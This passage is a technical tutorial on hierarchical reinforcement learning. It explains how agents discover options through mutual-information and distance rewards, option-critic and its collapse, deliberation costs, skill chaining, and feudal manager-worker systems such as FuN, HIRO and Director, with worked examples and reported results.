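The mutual information depends on whether the options are distinguishable, not on how far apart they take the agent. Suppose an agent starts at A in the six-state example and the discriminator sees only the state in which each option ends. If one option ends at A and the other at B, the discriminator can identify them perfectly, and the reward for each is 1 bit. The reward would be the same if the second option ended at F. Similarly, a robot can get the full reward by bending its joints slightly differently for each option, which is easier to learn than walking.

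Adding more labels may not make the agent explore enough, although it should help because the agent eventually runs out of nearby states. *Learning more skills through optimistic exploration* (Strouse, Baumli and colleagues, 2021) explains that when an option enters an unfamiliar state, the discriminator has no data for recognising it. With 128 labels, an option earns log₂ 128 = 7 bits in a state where the discriminator identifies it with certainty, but 0 bits where the discriminator gives every label equal probability. The agent therefore loses reward by exploring, even if the new state would make a good subgoal.

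Strouse and colleagues tested this in a four-rooms grid where an agent could reach 103 different end states from its starting corner. An ordinary agent learned no more than 30 distinguishable options and barely left the first room. Adding a visit-count bonus roughly tripled the number of options, and the agent explored all four rooms. These figures come from the best 10 of 20 runs for each method.

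A second bonus, which worked about as well, uses several discriminators and rewards the agent when they disagree:

(entropy of their average prediction) − (average entropy of their predictions)

Suppose there are two discriminators and two options. If, in some state, one discriminator assigns probability 1 to option 1 and the other assigns probability 1 to option 2, their average prediction is 50–50. The bonus is then 1 − 0 = 1 bit, which encourages the agent to collect more data in that state. If both discriminators predict 50–50 because both options often visit the state, the bonus is 1 − 1 = 0.

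This distinction mattered more in Atari, where the disagreement bonus increased the number of options across 57 games, while random network distillation, a general novelty bonus, gave no significant benefit. Strouse and colleagues suggest that general bonuses are a poor fit because the option reward keeps changing as the discriminator learns.

### Rewarding distance

Another remedy is to pay the options for how far they travel. Park, Choi and colleagues train a function φ that maps each state to a point in a learned space, and treat each label z as a direction in that space. The option reward for moving from s to s′ is

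(φ(s′) − φ(s)) · z

The agent could make this reward arbitrarily large by stretching the learned space, so the method requires φ(s) and φ(s′) to be no farther apart than s and s′ themselves. An option can then earn a large reward only by changing the state substantially. With this reward, the Ant learned to travel in many directions without being told which measurements described its position.

The distance is the straight-line distance between lists of measurements, so it depends on the units. Recording the robot's position in centimetres instead of metres would make travelling look a hundred times as important. The measure also fails for images, because two pictures can differ in most of their pixels even when they show nearby places.

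METRA replaces this measure with the minimum number of steps between two states. In practice, it requires φ to change by at most 1 per step. One suitable φ for the six-state example is 0 at A and B, 1 at C, 2 at D, and 3 at E and F. An option with z = 1 receives a total reward of 3 for going from A to F but nothing for going from A to B. Like an eigenoption, it is rewarded for the change in one learned quantity, and it leads through the doorway in the same direction.

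Park, Rybkin and Levine compared METRA with 11 earlier methods in five simulated environments. METRA was the only one that learned to move a four-legged robot and a humanoid in a variety of directions from camera images alone. It also gave the best or nearly the best results when a high-level policy used the options for new tasks. The researchers coloured the floor so that the images showed the robot's position, which made distance easier to learn.

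METRA measures distance in whichever direction is shorter, so it may undervalue journeys that are easy one way and hard the other. It can also favour long journeys that don't help with the eventual task. Some later methods therefore reintroduce the designer's preferences. *Group-Invariant Unsupervised Skill Discovery* (2026) describes one method that uses language to encourage options with different meanings and another that learns from examples of desirable changes. *COLLIE* (2026) cites work that steers options towards preferred regions or human values.

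Designers can also restrict what each option changes. In *Focused Skill Discovery*, Colaço Carr, Sun and Allen (2025) assume that the state is given as separate variables, such as the positions of different objects. They reward each option for controlling its own variables and penalise it for changing the others, so an option for picking up a tool should leave other objects where they are. Sequences of these options covered about three times as many states as sequences of ordinary options. The options also avoided unwanted side effects in later tasks whose rewards didn't account for those effects. Bagaria and colleagues' agent also narrows each subgoal to a few features, but it ignores changes to everything else, so it has no incentive to avoid side effects.

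### Inferring options from demonstrations

An agent that learns from recorded behaviour can avoid much of this exploration, because the demonstrators have already visited useful places. DIAYN offers a simple way to use such recordings, because its discriminator can estimate which existing option most likely produced a demonstration. The agent can copy only what its options already do. In one test, a simulated robot copied an expert that stood upright, did a flip or fell on its face, but not one that did a handstand.

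Latent-skill methods instead learn the options from the demonstrations. They assume that an unrecorded label, or code, influenced the demonstrator's actions, and they look for codes that make those actions easier to predict. Suppose several people walk from A in the six-state example, half to E and half to F, and nobody turns back. A model that knows only that a person is at D can only give each destination a probability of 1/2. A code meaning "going to F" removes this 1 bit of uncertainty.

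These methods usually limit how much information the codes can carry, to avoid giving every action its own code. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives two examples, SPiRL and OPAL, which learn a set of codes from recorded data and then use reinforcement learning to choose among them.

### Finding subgoals inside a sequence model

*Emergent temporal abstractions in autoregressive models enable hierarchical reinforcement learning* (Kobayashi, Schimpf and colleagues, 2025) looks for these codes inside a network that has already learned to predict behaviour. The agents had to visit coloured squares in a set order. In one environment, the agent moved around a 7 × 7 grid with eight colours. In the other, it controlled the joints of the Ant on a smaller grid with four colours. The agent received a reward of 1 for completing the sequence, and visiting a wrong colour ended the episode.

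Kobayashi and colleagues first trained a sequence model to predict an expert's next action from the expert's past observations and actions. The training data didn't include the experts' goals, but the model's internal activity came to reflect them. A simple classifier could often identify the current subgoal from activity in the middle layers. The researchers also used the correct subgoal labels to train a small controller for each subgoal that altered this activity. Switching the controllers on in the right order made the model complete new sequences of subgoals.

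The next step was to find the controllers without labels. The researchers froze the sequence model and added a second network, the metacontroller, which has three main parts:

- The encoder reads the whole recording, including what happens later, and proposes a code for the current moment.
- The switch decides whether to adopt the new code or keep the old one.
- The decoder turns the code into a controller that changes the sequence model's internal activity.

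The switch produces a number β between 0 and 1, and the code at time t is

zₜ = β × (proposed code) + (1 − β) × zₜ₋₁

The agent continues with the same code when β is close to 0 and switches to a new one when β is close to 1. The metacontroller learns to predict the expert's actions, with a penalty for the amount of information in the codes.

β stayed near 0 for long stretches and jumped to nearly 1 when the expert moved on to a new subgoal, even though this objective contains no subgoal term and no direct penalty for switching. Each code therefore behaves like an option, with the switch as its termination condition.

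The codes controlled behaviour less precisely than they marked its timing. When the researchers inserted a code for going to the blue square partway through an episode, the success rate rose from 23% to 36%. For a pair of colours that never occurred in that order in the recordings, the rate rose from 10% to 24%. The inserted codes came from randomly generated behaviour, which may have made them less reliable.

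### Learning to choose the codes

The encoder can't guide an agent in a new episode because it requires information from later in the episode. Kobayashi and colleagues therefore replaced it with a high-level policy that uses only past information and is trained on the task reward. The policy picks a code, the frozen networks turn it into actions, and the policy picks again when the switch signals a change. The researchers call this internal reinforcement learning.

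They tested it on longer sequences than the recordings contained. In the grid, each subgoal was a fixed pair of colours. Each recorded task combined three pairs and the test combined six, and none of the test's transitions from one pair to the next appeared in the recordings.

With the ordinary approach, which samples and reinforces one action at a time, the pretrained model completed the sequence only about once in a million attempts, so it received too little reward to learn from. Choosing among the codes made early successes much more likely, and the agent later reached a high success rate in both environments. A version that picked a new code at every step also started well but failed to improve. Longer-lasting codes therefore seem to help the agent work out which decisions earned the reward, as well as explore.

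Freezing the sequence model was essential. When the researchers trained both networks together, the metacontroller usually switched once at the start and kept the same code for the rest of the episode. This still satisfied the training objective, probably because the sequence model could adapt until one code described the whole recording. Such a code could not be used to recombine parts of a task, and reinforcement learning with it failed. CompILE, an earlier latent-skill method, also failed.

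Kobayashi and colleagues built both environments out of subgoals. Every expert pursued one target at a time, so there was a correct set of switches between targets to recover. People cooking a meal may pursue several aims at once or change their minds gradually, and we can't tell from these experiments how the method would divide such behaviour. The researchers urge caution about applying the results to larger models and less controlled tasks.

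The metacontroller's subgoals came from the recordings, so the final task reward affected only how the agent combined them. Whoever chose the experts' tasks had therefore determined most of the intermediate goals available to the agent.

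## Learning options directly from the task reward

An agent can also learn options by adjusting them to earn more task reward, without recordings, novelty scores or a state graph. The best-known method of this kind is option-critic, which Bacon, Harb and Precup (2016) introduced in *The Option-Critic Architecture*. The designer chooses only the number of options. Every option can start in any state, and none has its own subgoal or reward. The agent simultaneously learns how each option acts, when it stops and when to choose it.

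### How an option learns to act

One part of the agent, the critic, estimates values, and the rest of the agent uses these estimates to improve its behaviour. Let Q(s, o, a) be the expected return from taking action a in state s while running option o. The value of running the option from s is the average over the actions it might take:

Q(s, o) = Σ π_o(a | s) Q(s, o, a)

A small change in the action probabilities at s changes this value by

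Σ (change in π_o(a | s)) × Q(s, o, a)

plus any effect on later steps. The probabilities must add up to 1, so the agent gains by moving probability from actions with low values to actions with high ones. The effects on later steps have the same form, and the full gradient adds them up over all the states and options that follow, with later ones counting for less.

In practice, the agent makes a small update after each action:

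θ ← θ + α ∇log π_o(a | s) Q(s, o, a)

Here θ stands for the parameters of the option's policy, α is a step size, and ∇ gives the direction in which the quantity after it rises fastest. Without the logarithm, likely actions would get more updates because the agent takes them more often.

Q(s, o, a) includes task reward that arrives after the option has stopped, so an option that happens to lead to a door is also trained on the reward the agent receives beyond it. An option with its own subgoal is usually trained only on its option reward.

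### How an option learns to stop

The agent decides whether to stop an option each time it arrives in a new state s′. If it continues, it can expect a return of Q(s′, o). If it stops, the high-level policy chooses again, which is worth V(s′), the average value of the options it might choose. The expected value on arrival is therefore

U(s′, o) = (1 − β_o(s′)) Q(s′, o) + β_o(s′) V(s′)

which we can rearrange as

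U(s′, o) = Q(s′, o) − β_o(s′) A(s′, o)

where A(s′, o) = Q(s′, o) − V(s′) is the advantage of continuing. Raising the stopping probability by a small amount δ changes the value by −δ × A(s′, o). This is a gain if the advantage is negative and a loss if it is positive, so the update is

ϑ ← ϑ − α ∇β_o(s′) A(s′, o)

where ϑ stands for the parameters of the termination condition.

Suppose reaching F in the six-state example earns a reward of 1 and ends the episode, with γ = 0.9. The agent has two options. The left option runs to A and stops, after which the agent always picks the right option, which runs to F. The agent has just reached C while running the left option. If it continues, it will reach F in four moves by way of A, so the left option is worth 0.9³ = 0.729. The right option reaches F in two moves, so it is worth 0.9. If the high-level policy picks each option half the time at C,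 then V(C) is 0.8145.

The left option has an advantage of 0.729 − 0.8145 = −0.0855, so the update makes it more likely to stop at C. Raising its stopping probability from 0.5 to 0.6 would raise the value on arrival from about 0.772 to 0.780. The right option has an advantage of +0.0855, so the update makes it less likely to stop there. If the reward moves to A, the left option becomes better at C and the signs of both advantages reverse. An option therefore learns to stop where the alternatives look better, whether or not that state is special in any other way.

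### Where the learned options stopped

Bacon and colleagues first tested option-critic in a four-rooms grid where moves failed a third of the time. The goal stayed in the east doorway for 1,000 episodes, then moved to a random place in the lower right room. Averaged over 350 runs, agents with four or eight options learned the original task about as fast as two agents without options, and they recovered faster when the goal moved. The options were most likely to stop near doorways, although nobody had marked these as subgoals. This fits the hunch that doorways are useful, but the original goal was also in a doorway, which may have influenced the result.

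In Pinball, a game of steering a ball around obstacles, the agent learned a nearly optimal set of options within 40 episodes. It regularly used one of them near the goal.

The researchers also trained agents with eight options on four Atari games, using only the images on the screen. These agents outscored the original DQN, which has no options, in three of the games: Asterix, Seaquest and Zaxxon. When an agent had only two options in Seaquest, a submarine game, one option specialised in moving up and the other in moving down, and neither had an obvious place as its subgoal.

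The Atari agents didn't learn from the task reward alone. Their options tended to become shorter during training, so Bacon and colleagues added 0.01 to every advantage to make the options less likely to stop. They also encouraged some randomness in each option's actions.

### Option collapse

In option collapse, either every option lasts only one step or one option does everything. The task reward doesn't penalize either outcome, since the agent can earn the highest possible return by choosing a suitable option at every step or by running a single option with an optimal policy.

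The stopping update pushes the agent towards one-step options. Suppose the high-level policy in the six-state example always picks the best option, so that V(C) is 0.9. The left option then has an advantage of −0.171, and the right option has an advantage of 0. No option can have a positive advantage, because none is worth more than the best one. The update therefore either raises a stopping probability or leaves it unchanged.

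Errors in the critic's estimates make this worse. If the agent briefly estimates the right option's value at 0.88 and a near-copy's at 0.89, the update makes the right option more likely to stop. Correcting the estimates later doesn't undo the change. Harb, Bacon and colleagues (2017) found in *When Waiting is not an Option* that stopping probabilities in Atari games quickly rose to 100% when they did nothing to prevent it.

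One option can also come to dominate if it improves faster than the others early in training and they then get too little practice. Kobayashi and colleagues' metacontroller failed in a similar way when they trained it together with its sequence model.

We can detect both forms by measuring how long options last and how much of the time each one runs. Length alone can be misleading. If the agent stops an option after every step but keeps choosing the same one, the average length is one step even though that option runs the whole time. In a four-rooms test in *Opportunity-Cost Option-Critic* (Ammoura, Kayal and Daher, 2026), option-critic's options lasted 1.46 steps on average. The agent stopped an option about 17 times per episode but switched to a different one only about seven times, so it usually chose the same option again.

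### What extra options contribute

If the options barely last longer than primitive actions, something else must explain why agents with more of them do better. Liu and Jing (2026), in *When Do Options Help?*, tested whether the improvement depends on how long options last by forcing every option to stop after each step. They used a version of four rooms in which every move gives a reward of −1 and episodes end after at most 1,000 steps. Going from one option to eight cut the expected number of steps from 962.5 to 117.4 with learned stopping, and from 963.2 to 122.5 with forced stopping. The improvement didn't depend on options lasting more than one step.

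Liu and Jing trace it to a fault in how the options learn to act. The original four-rooms agent greatly magnified small differences between preferences when it turned them into action probabilities. One slightly encouraging result could make an action almost certain, after which the option practically stopped trying the others. In one set of tests, a typical option had settled on a wrong action in about 59% of states, regardless of how many options the agent had. But extra options served as backups for each other, so the share of states in which every option was wrong fell from 59% with one option to 4% with eight.

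Exploration inside the option fixed the fault more directly. When a single option trained with the original reward took random actions 10% of the time in the second half of training, the expected number of steps fell from 307 to 55. With eight options, the same change raised it slightly, from 56 to 60.

These findings also cast some doubt on the 2016 transfer experiment. One of the agents without options used the same settings for choosing actions, so it may have had the same fault and no backups. But Liu and Jing kept the goal in one place, so they didn't test this directly.

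With the original reward, the effect of learned stopping depended on the number of options. Compared with forced stopping, it reduced the number of steps late in training by 12–24% with two options, made little difference with four, and increased the number by 11–37% with eight. Liu and Jing argue that learned stopping can interfere with exploration. When an option that looks good keeps running, the high-level policy has fewer chances to try the others, which matters more when there are many of them.

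### Charging the agent for stopping

Researchers have tried several ways to prevent option collapse, each adding a preference that the task reward doesn't contain. Harb and colleagues added a preference for deciding less often. Their agent is penalized by a deliberation cost, η, whenever an option stops, because choosing a new option takes time and computation. The stopping update then uses A(s′, o) + η in place of A(s′, o), so an option continues unless an alternative is better by more than η.

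In the six-state example, suppose again that the high-level policy always picks the best option, and that the cost affects only the stopping update. With η = 0.05, the right option's adjusted advantage is 0.05, so the update makes it less likely to stop. The left option's adjusted advantage is −0.121, so it still learns to stop. With η = 0.2, the left option's adjusted advantage is also positive, and the agent learns to walk all the way to A before turning round.

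These are Harb and colleagues' final Atari scores with this version of the cost:

| Cost η | Amidar | Asterix | Breakout | Hero |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 512 | 1,950 | 395 | 2,625 |
| 0.01 | 535 | 4,700 | 421 | 19,805 |
| 0.02 | 880 | 5,400 | 430 | 20,100 |
| 0.03 | 854 | 3,000 | 363 | 13,490 |

A deliberation cost of 0.02 worked best in all four games. In Amidar, which is played on a grid of paths, an agent with a deliberation cost kept the same option for long stretches and ended it at certain intersections, where it had to choose a direction. Another version, which also accounted for future deliberation costs, gave erratic results. In Hero, for example, it scored 0 with a cost of 0.005 and 19,745 with 0.03.

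A suitable cost depends on the scale of the rewards, because a cost of 0.02 has little effect when option values differ by hundreds of points. Ammoura and colleagues therefore vary the cost, setting it to the current option's value minus that of the best alternative, or to 0 if the current option is no better. At C in the six-state example, the cost would be 0.171 for the right option and 0 for the left.

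The agent can't learn a useful cost by maximising its return, because every charge lowers the return, making 0 the best cost. Ammoura and colleagues therefore had to train the cost with a separate objective. This is a particularly clear case of the task reward not favouring longer options.

They compared their method with ordinary option-critic, a fixed cost, and a flexible cost that falls as an option lasts longer. All the agents had four options and reached the goal in every test episode:

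| Method | Steps to goal | Stops | Switches | Steps per option |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Option-critic | 26.6 | 17.1 | 7.4 | 1.5 |
| Fixed cost (0.01) | 30.2 | 11.5 | 5.2 | 2.3 |
| Flexible cost | 68.7 | 1.6 | 1.0 | 27.3 |
| Value-gap cost | 19.1 | 6.7 | 5.0 | 3.0 |

The flexible cost produced much longer options, but the agent took more than twice as many steps to reach the goal as an ordinary option-critic agent. It was now closer to the opposite form of collapse, staying with an option for too long.

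The value-gap agent also adapted faster when the goal moved in Pinball. It reached the new goal in 52% of the first ten episodes, compared with 18% for a fixed cost and 15% for the flexible cost. Each method had only ten runs, and the results varied widely.

### Making endings predictable

Harutyunyan, Dabney and colleagues (2019), in *The Termination Critic*, remove the task reward from the stopping decision altogether. The option's policy still learns from the task reward, but its termination condition learns to make the final state predictable. It does this by minimising the entropy

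H(X | o)

where X is the state in which option o stops. An option that stops at C half the time and at D half the time has an entropy of 1 bit. One that always stops at D has an entropy of 0, but so does one that always stops at B. The objective therefore favours a single end point without indicating which one is useful. In a small test environment, the method tended to settle on the state that the option was already most likely to reach.

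Harutyunyan and colleagues compared the termination critic with deliberation cost in a four-rooms task where the goal moved every 20 episodes. The termination critic's options mostly stopped in small, distinct regions, and the agent learned faster. Options trained with a deliberation cost tended to stop either everywhere or nowhere.

The researchers then used the learned options for planning. Options trained with a deliberation cost were only slightly better than primitive actions alone. The termination critic's options did about as well as the better options that led to randomly chosen places. Predictable endings therefore made the options useful, but this test is little evidence that the method found especially good places to end.

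*Learning Diverse Options via InfoMax Termination Critic* (2020) uses a similar approach but aims for diverse options. Options can be predictable and still be copies of one another, and favoring diversity makes this less likely.

### Adding other signals

Sudden changes in the agent's experience can also suggest where an option should stop. Arumugam, Fan and Liu (2025), in *Enhancing Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning through Change Point Detection in Time Series*, train a neural network to detect such changes, using jumps in reward and in prediction error as examples. They use the detected change points in three ways:

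- Options learn to stop near change points.
- Each option begins by imitating the behaviour between two change points.
- An extra training term encourages different options to choose different actions.

In four rooms, this reduced the average number of steps by 36% with four options and 32% with eight, compared with ordinary option-critic. The improvement was about 65% in the 200 episodes after the goal moved. In Pinball, the agent's reward peaked at about 9,500, compared with about 8,500 for option-critic. The tests used all three changes together, so we can't tell how much each one helped.

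The designers' choice of signals matters because random events can distort a signal based on prediction error, just as they distort a novelty bonus. Arumugam and colleagues acknowledge this weakness.

Liu, Machado and colleagues (2017), in *The Eigenoption-Critic Framework*, combine the task reward with the option reward from eigenoptions:

r = α × (eigenoption reward) + (1 − α) × (task reward)

Setting α to 0 gives ordinary option-critic, while setting it to 1 trains the options only to follow the eigenvectors. The high-level policy always learns from the task reward alone.

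In a four-rooms test where the goal moved every 1,000 episodes, ordinary option-critic eventually did best on the first goal. The mixed reward did better on most later goals, especially when the goal moved to a different room, and α = 0.75 worked best overall. Liu and colleagues think this happened because options trained only on the task reward become tailored to one task, while the eigenvectors keep the agent exploring.

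### Working backwards from the goal

Skill chaining, which Konidaris and Barto introduced in 2009, also starts from the task but gives each option an explicit subgoal. Murphy describes the procedure:

1. The agent trains an option to reach the task's goal.
2. It learns which states the option can reliably start from, by recording where it reaches the goal within a time limit.
3. It trains a new option to reach any of those states.
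4. It repeats the process, so that each new option leads to a place where the previous one can start.

Suppose the goal in the six-state example is F and each option has a time limit of one move. The first option can start from D or E, so the second option's subgoal is to reach either of them, which it can do from C by moving to D. The third option's subgoal is then to reach C, and it can start from A or B. With a time limit of two moves, the first option can also start from C, and the agent needs only one more option to cover A and B.

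The subgoals therefore depend on the goal, the layout and how far each option can reliably take the agent. A doorway may become a subgoal because it is where the next option can start, even though the method doesn't look for bottlenecks. If the goal moves to B, the chain leads out of the right-hand room instead.

Skill chaining needs a task with an explicit goal state and, like diverse density, can't start until the agent has reached the goal without options. Bacon and colleagues point out that in the original Pinball experiments the agent had to wait ten episodes before it could use each new option, whereas option-critic uses all its options from the start. Deep skill chaining, which Bagaria and Konidaris introduced in 2020, uses neural networks to extend the approach to more complex continuous environments, but Murphy notes that it still needs strong initial exploration.

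### Learning the option rewards

Option-critic has no option rewards, while skill chaining sets them by a fixed rule. *Discovery of Options via Meta-Learned Subgoals* (2021), by Vivek Veeriah and others, introduces MODAC, an agent that combines some of the advantages of both by learning its option rewards from the task reward.

The idea is to ask how a small change to an option reward would affect the agent's performance after training. If w stands for the parameters of the option reward, and θ′ for the option policy's parameters after training on it, the chain rule gives

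d(task return)/dw = d(task return)/dθ′ × dθ′/dw

The agent has to differentiate through the training step to calculate dθ′/dw, which measures how the reward changes what the option learns. The result is called a meta-gradient.

For example, suppose raising the option reward for reaching D by 0.1 would make the trained option reach D five percentage points more often, and each percentage point adds 0.002 to the average task return. The change would add 0.01 to the return, so the agent raises the reward for D. If reaching D more often lowered the return, the agent would reduce that reward instead.

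MODAC learns from many tasks at once, which favours options that are useful for more than one goal. In grid environments and DeepMind Lab, a set of three-dimensional environments, it learned options for a variety of important behaviours that the training tasks required. The designer still influences these options by choosing the tasks. In the six-state example, an option that ends at D helps with every task if half of them lead from the left-hand room to E and half to F, but training does not favour that option if every task stays in the left-hand room.

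## Having a manager set goals for a worker

Unlike MODAC, manager-worker systems split the problem between two policies. The manager, a high-level policy, learns from the task reward which goals to set. The worker, a goal-conditioned policy, receives an option reward for reaching them. The manager can set a new goal every few steps, so the agent isn't limited to a short list of options.

### Rewarding obedience

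The approach goes back to Dayan and Hinton (1992), in *Feudal Reinforcement Learning*, who modelled their agent on a feudal estate. Each manager gives commands to the level below and takes commands from the level above. Two principles govern the arrangement:

- Reward hiding: a manager rewards the level below for carrying out its command, whether or not this leads to any task reward.
- Information hiding: each level sees only the detail it needs. A manager doesn't see how the level below carried out a command, and the level below doesn't see what the command was for.

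Suppose the task reward in the six-state example is at B, and the manager sees only which room the agent is in. The agent is at C, and the manager mistakenly sets the right-hand room as the goal. The worker earns its option reward for moving to D, even though this takes the agent further from B, and earns nothing for moving to B, even though the agent collects the task reward there. The worker can therefore learn to cross the doorway before the manager has learned where the reward is, and this skill remains useful if the reward later moves to F.

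Dayan and Hinton tested their system in a 32 × 32 maze with a barrier. They divided the maze into quarters, then each quarter into quarters, and so on down to single squares. The manager of a region could order a move north, south, east or west, or a search for the goal within the current area. The manager learned from the result of a command only if the levels below had obeyed it.

The feudal agent was slower than ordinary Q-learning at first, because it wasted many moves on impossible commands and searches in the wrong places. It then learned to reach the goal much more quickly. The same thing happened after the researchers moved the goal. In mazes of different sizes, the feudal agent overtook Q-learning sooner when the maze was more complex. Dayan and Hinton warn that they made little effort to tune either system, so the size of the advantage is uncertain.

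The arrangement has drawbacks even when it works. Workers have to learn to obey every command, including those that don't help with the task. A manager also can't distinguish between two squares in the same region, even if a wall separates them, and this can make a problem impossible to solve. In one part of the maze, the trained agent went north when south would have been better.

The designers drew the regions, so the possible subgoals were fixed in advance and the task reward affected only which ones the managers chose. In later systems, the agent also learned the goal space.

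### Goals as directions

*FeUdal Networks for Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning* (Vezhnevets, Osindero and colleagues, 2017) introduced a neural-network version called FuN. The network turns each game screen into a list of numbers s, which represents the state for the manager. The manager's goal g is a direction in this learned space. The same direction can be useful in many states, and Vezhnevets and colleagues thought it more realistic to expect a worker to move in a given direction than to reach any point the manager might choose.

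The worker's option reward at time t is

(1/c) Σ cos(sₜ − sₜ₋ᵢ, gₜ₋ᵢ)

where the sum runs from i = 1 to c, and c was 10 in the experiments. The cosine is 1 if the agent has moved in exactly the direction of the goal, 0 if it has moved at right angles to it, and −1 if it has moved the opposite way.

The manager learns by comparing its goal with where the agent went over the next c steps. It changes g in the direction

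A × ∇cos(sₜ₊c − sₜ, gₜ)

where A is the task return minus the return the manager expected. Suppose the goal pointed right but the agent went up. If the return was better than expected, the update turns the goal upwards. If it was worse, the update turns the goal away from that direction. The manager can therefore learn which changes of state are worthwhile without learning which actions produce them.

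FuN relaxes reward hiding by training the worker to maximise the task reward plus α times the option reward. A worker trained on the option reward alone did worse than one trained on both, but better than several other variants, including one whose goals were fixed points instead of directions.

FuN solved the first room of Montezuma's Revenge in under 200 million steps, while a recurrent network without a hierarchy needed over 300 million. FuN went on to score up to 2,600 points. It also did much better in several other games that require long-term planning, but the recurrent network did better in Seaquest, Breakout and Alien. The learning curves average the best five of 100 runs with different settings, so they show what each method can achieve with extensive tuning.

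To see what the goals meant, Vezhnevets and colleagues looked for the later state that best matched each goal's direction. In the first room of Montezuma's Revenge, many goals pointed to the same few places, including the ladder and the key. Other researchers had chosen roughly these two places as subgoals by hand. In Seaquest, Vezhnevets and colleagues held one goal fixed for a whole episode and watched the worker. Different goals sent the submarine to different areas, and one made it surface for air.

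### Goals as changes of position

A direction in a learned space means little until the agent has learned the space. Nachum, Gu and colleagues (2018), in *Data-Efficient Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning*, avoid this delay by expressing goals in the agent's raw measurements. In their system, HIRO, the manager sets a desired change of state g every ten steps. For a move from s to s′, the worker's reward is

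r = −‖s + g − s′‖

which is minus the distance between the state the manager asked for and the state the agent reached. The worker doesn't receive the task reward.

Suppose a robot is at (0, 0) and the manager sets the goal (3, 4). The robot's final destination is (6, 0), on the far side of a wall, and the task reward at each step is minus the straight-line distance to it. The robot can move to either of two positions:

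| New position | Worker's reward | Task reward |
|---|---|---|
| (0, 1) | −√(3² + 3²) = −4.24 | −√(6² + 1²) = −6.08 |
| (1, 0) | −√(2² + 4²) = −4.47 | −√(5² + 0²) = −5.00 |

The worker receives a higher reward for moving to (0, 1), even though this move has the lower task reward. The manager receives the sum of the task rewards over all ten steps and uses the returns that follow to learn whether the detour was worthwhile. After the move to (0, 1), HIRO changes the goal to (3, 3) so that the target stays in the same place.

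FuN's cosine would also be higher for (0, 1), at 0.8 against 0.6. But the cosine doesn't depend on distance, so the robot would score as well for overshooting the target as for stopping there.

Nachum and colleagues tested HIRO on the Ant. In three tasks, the robot had to walk round a U-shaped corridor, push a block aside without jamming it in the way, or push a block into a gap and walk across. The best policies found in 10 million steps succeeded 99%, 92% and 66% of the time respectively, averaged over ten runs. A version with FuN's learned goals, cosine reward and manager update never succeeded. The researchers built this approximation of FuN themselves because the original code wasn't available, and the tasks were very different from Atari games.

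HIRO's goals specified the position and orientation of the robot's body and the positions of its limbs. Nachum and colleagues displayed these goals as target poses, which led the robot in sequence round the block and towards its destination. The designers made the manager's task much easier by using a reward that measured the distance to the destination at every step, so the manager didn't have to find a rare reward by chance.

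### Goals that can be shown as images

Raw measurements make poor goals when the agent sees through a camera, because the manager would have to choose every pixel of a target image. *Deep Hierarchical Planning from Pixels* (Hafner, Lee and colleagues, 2022) lets the manager choose from a compact set of codes. Its agent, Director, learns a world model, a network that summarises what the agent has seen and predicts what will happen next. A second network compresses each summary of 1,024 numbers into a code made of eight choices, each with eight alternatives. This gives about 16.8 million possible goals, which are much easier to choose among than points in a 1,024-dimensional space.

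Every eight steps, the manager picks a code, and the network expands it into a goal g in the world model's space. The worker earns

(g · s′) / m²

where m is the length of g or s′, whichever is greater. This is the cosine multiplied by a penalty for a difference in length. The worker receives no task reward in the standard version, so Director keeps reward hiding. The manager maximises the task reward plus a smaller bonus for reaching states that the compression network reproduces poorly, which tend to be unfamiliar ones.

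Director was the only agent tested that learned to reach the goal in all four mazes. The Ant robot had only a first-person camera and a sense of its own body, and it received a task reward only when it touched the goal. A similar agent without a hierarchy succeeded only in the smallest maze. Director also learned to step on up to six coloured pads in the right order, while an agent that explored one action at a time failed completely with six.

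The world model can turn a goal back into an image, so people can see the manager's goals. In one Ant maze, the first goal showed a purple wall in the middle, the next showed the reward object, and the last showed the wall behind the object, which made the robot step onto it. In Crafter, a survival game, the goals showed more wood and stone in the inventory, and a cave or small island to hide in at nightfall. For a walking robot, the goals showed a forward-leaning pose, and the worker chose the leg movements.

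Some goals resembled final outcomes more than intermediate steps. In Pong, the manager's goal was a higher number on the score display, and the worker achieved it by beating the opponent. In a three-dimensional maze, the goals showed the animation that plays after the agent collects the reward. The worker had no direct access to the task reward, but these images gave it much the same information. They were still imperfect substitutes for the task reward, because the worker would earn the same option reward for anything else that produced the same picture.

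Across 55 Atari games and other standard tests, Director learned many tasks without giving the worker any task reward, but it matched the agent without a hierarchy only when the worker also received that reward. Hafner and colleagues also point out that each goal specifies a complete state. The worker often learned to ignore details it couldn't achieve, such as the texture of the walls, but the manager had no way to mark them as irrelevant.

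### How often to set goals

If the manager sets goals too often, it makes almost as many decisions as an agent without a hierarchy. If it sets them too rarely, mistakes can build up before it can correct them. In *S3*, Srivastava and Jerath (2026) tried intervals of 5, 10, 20, 50 and 100 steps in an Ant maze. The agent finished fastest with an interval of 10. Learning was comparable with an interval of 20 but unstable with 50 or more.

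The effect can be smaller than this suggests. When Vezhnevets and colleagues shortened the manager's horizon in FuN from ten steps to one, performance fell less than when they removed other parts of the design.

A goal can also take longer than one interval to reach. Director's manager could set a goal much more than eight steps away and keep setting it until the worker arrived. In the Ant maze, it used more intermediate goals early in training, then fewer and more distant ones as the worker improved. With a fixed interval, though, the worker may reach a goal early and have to wait for the next one.

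### A worker that keeps changing

The manager and worker usually learn at the same time, so the same goal can have different results at different stages of training. Suppose a robot's manager sets a doorway as the goal early on, and the robot falls over. The agent records a bad result for that goal, even though the worker may later learn to reach the doorway easily.

HIRO deals with this by replacing old goals in its records with ones that better explain what the worker did. This clearly improved results in the two tasks with blocks, and *Inter-Level Cooperation in Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning* (2019) found a similar improvement with a separate implementation. Director avoids the problem by training both policies on imagined experience, which its world model can regenerate as the worker changes.

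Another solution is to train the worker first and then freeze it. Nachum and colleagues tried this with 2 million steps of training on random goals. It helped in a simple apple-collecting task but hurt performance in the harder navigation tasks, where the worker needed to learn new movements as it reached new places.

### Choosing goals the worker can reach reliably

Early in training, the manager may set goals the worker can't reach. An earlier method, HRAC, restricts the manager to goals that should be reachable within a set number of steps. Srivastava and Jerath argue that this is not enough, because a worker may be able to reach a goal, but not reliably. For example, it might get through a narrow doorway only some of the time but reach a nearby junction almost every time.

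The S3 method trains a network to predict where the agent will be when the manager next sets a goal. The network outputs a distribution of positions, and S3 measures its spread by adding the variances of the separate measurements. Suppose one goal leaves the agent at position 0 or 4, and another leaves it at 1.9 or 2.1, with both outcomes equally likely in each case. The average position is 2 for both goals, but the variance is 4 for the first and only 0.01 for the second.

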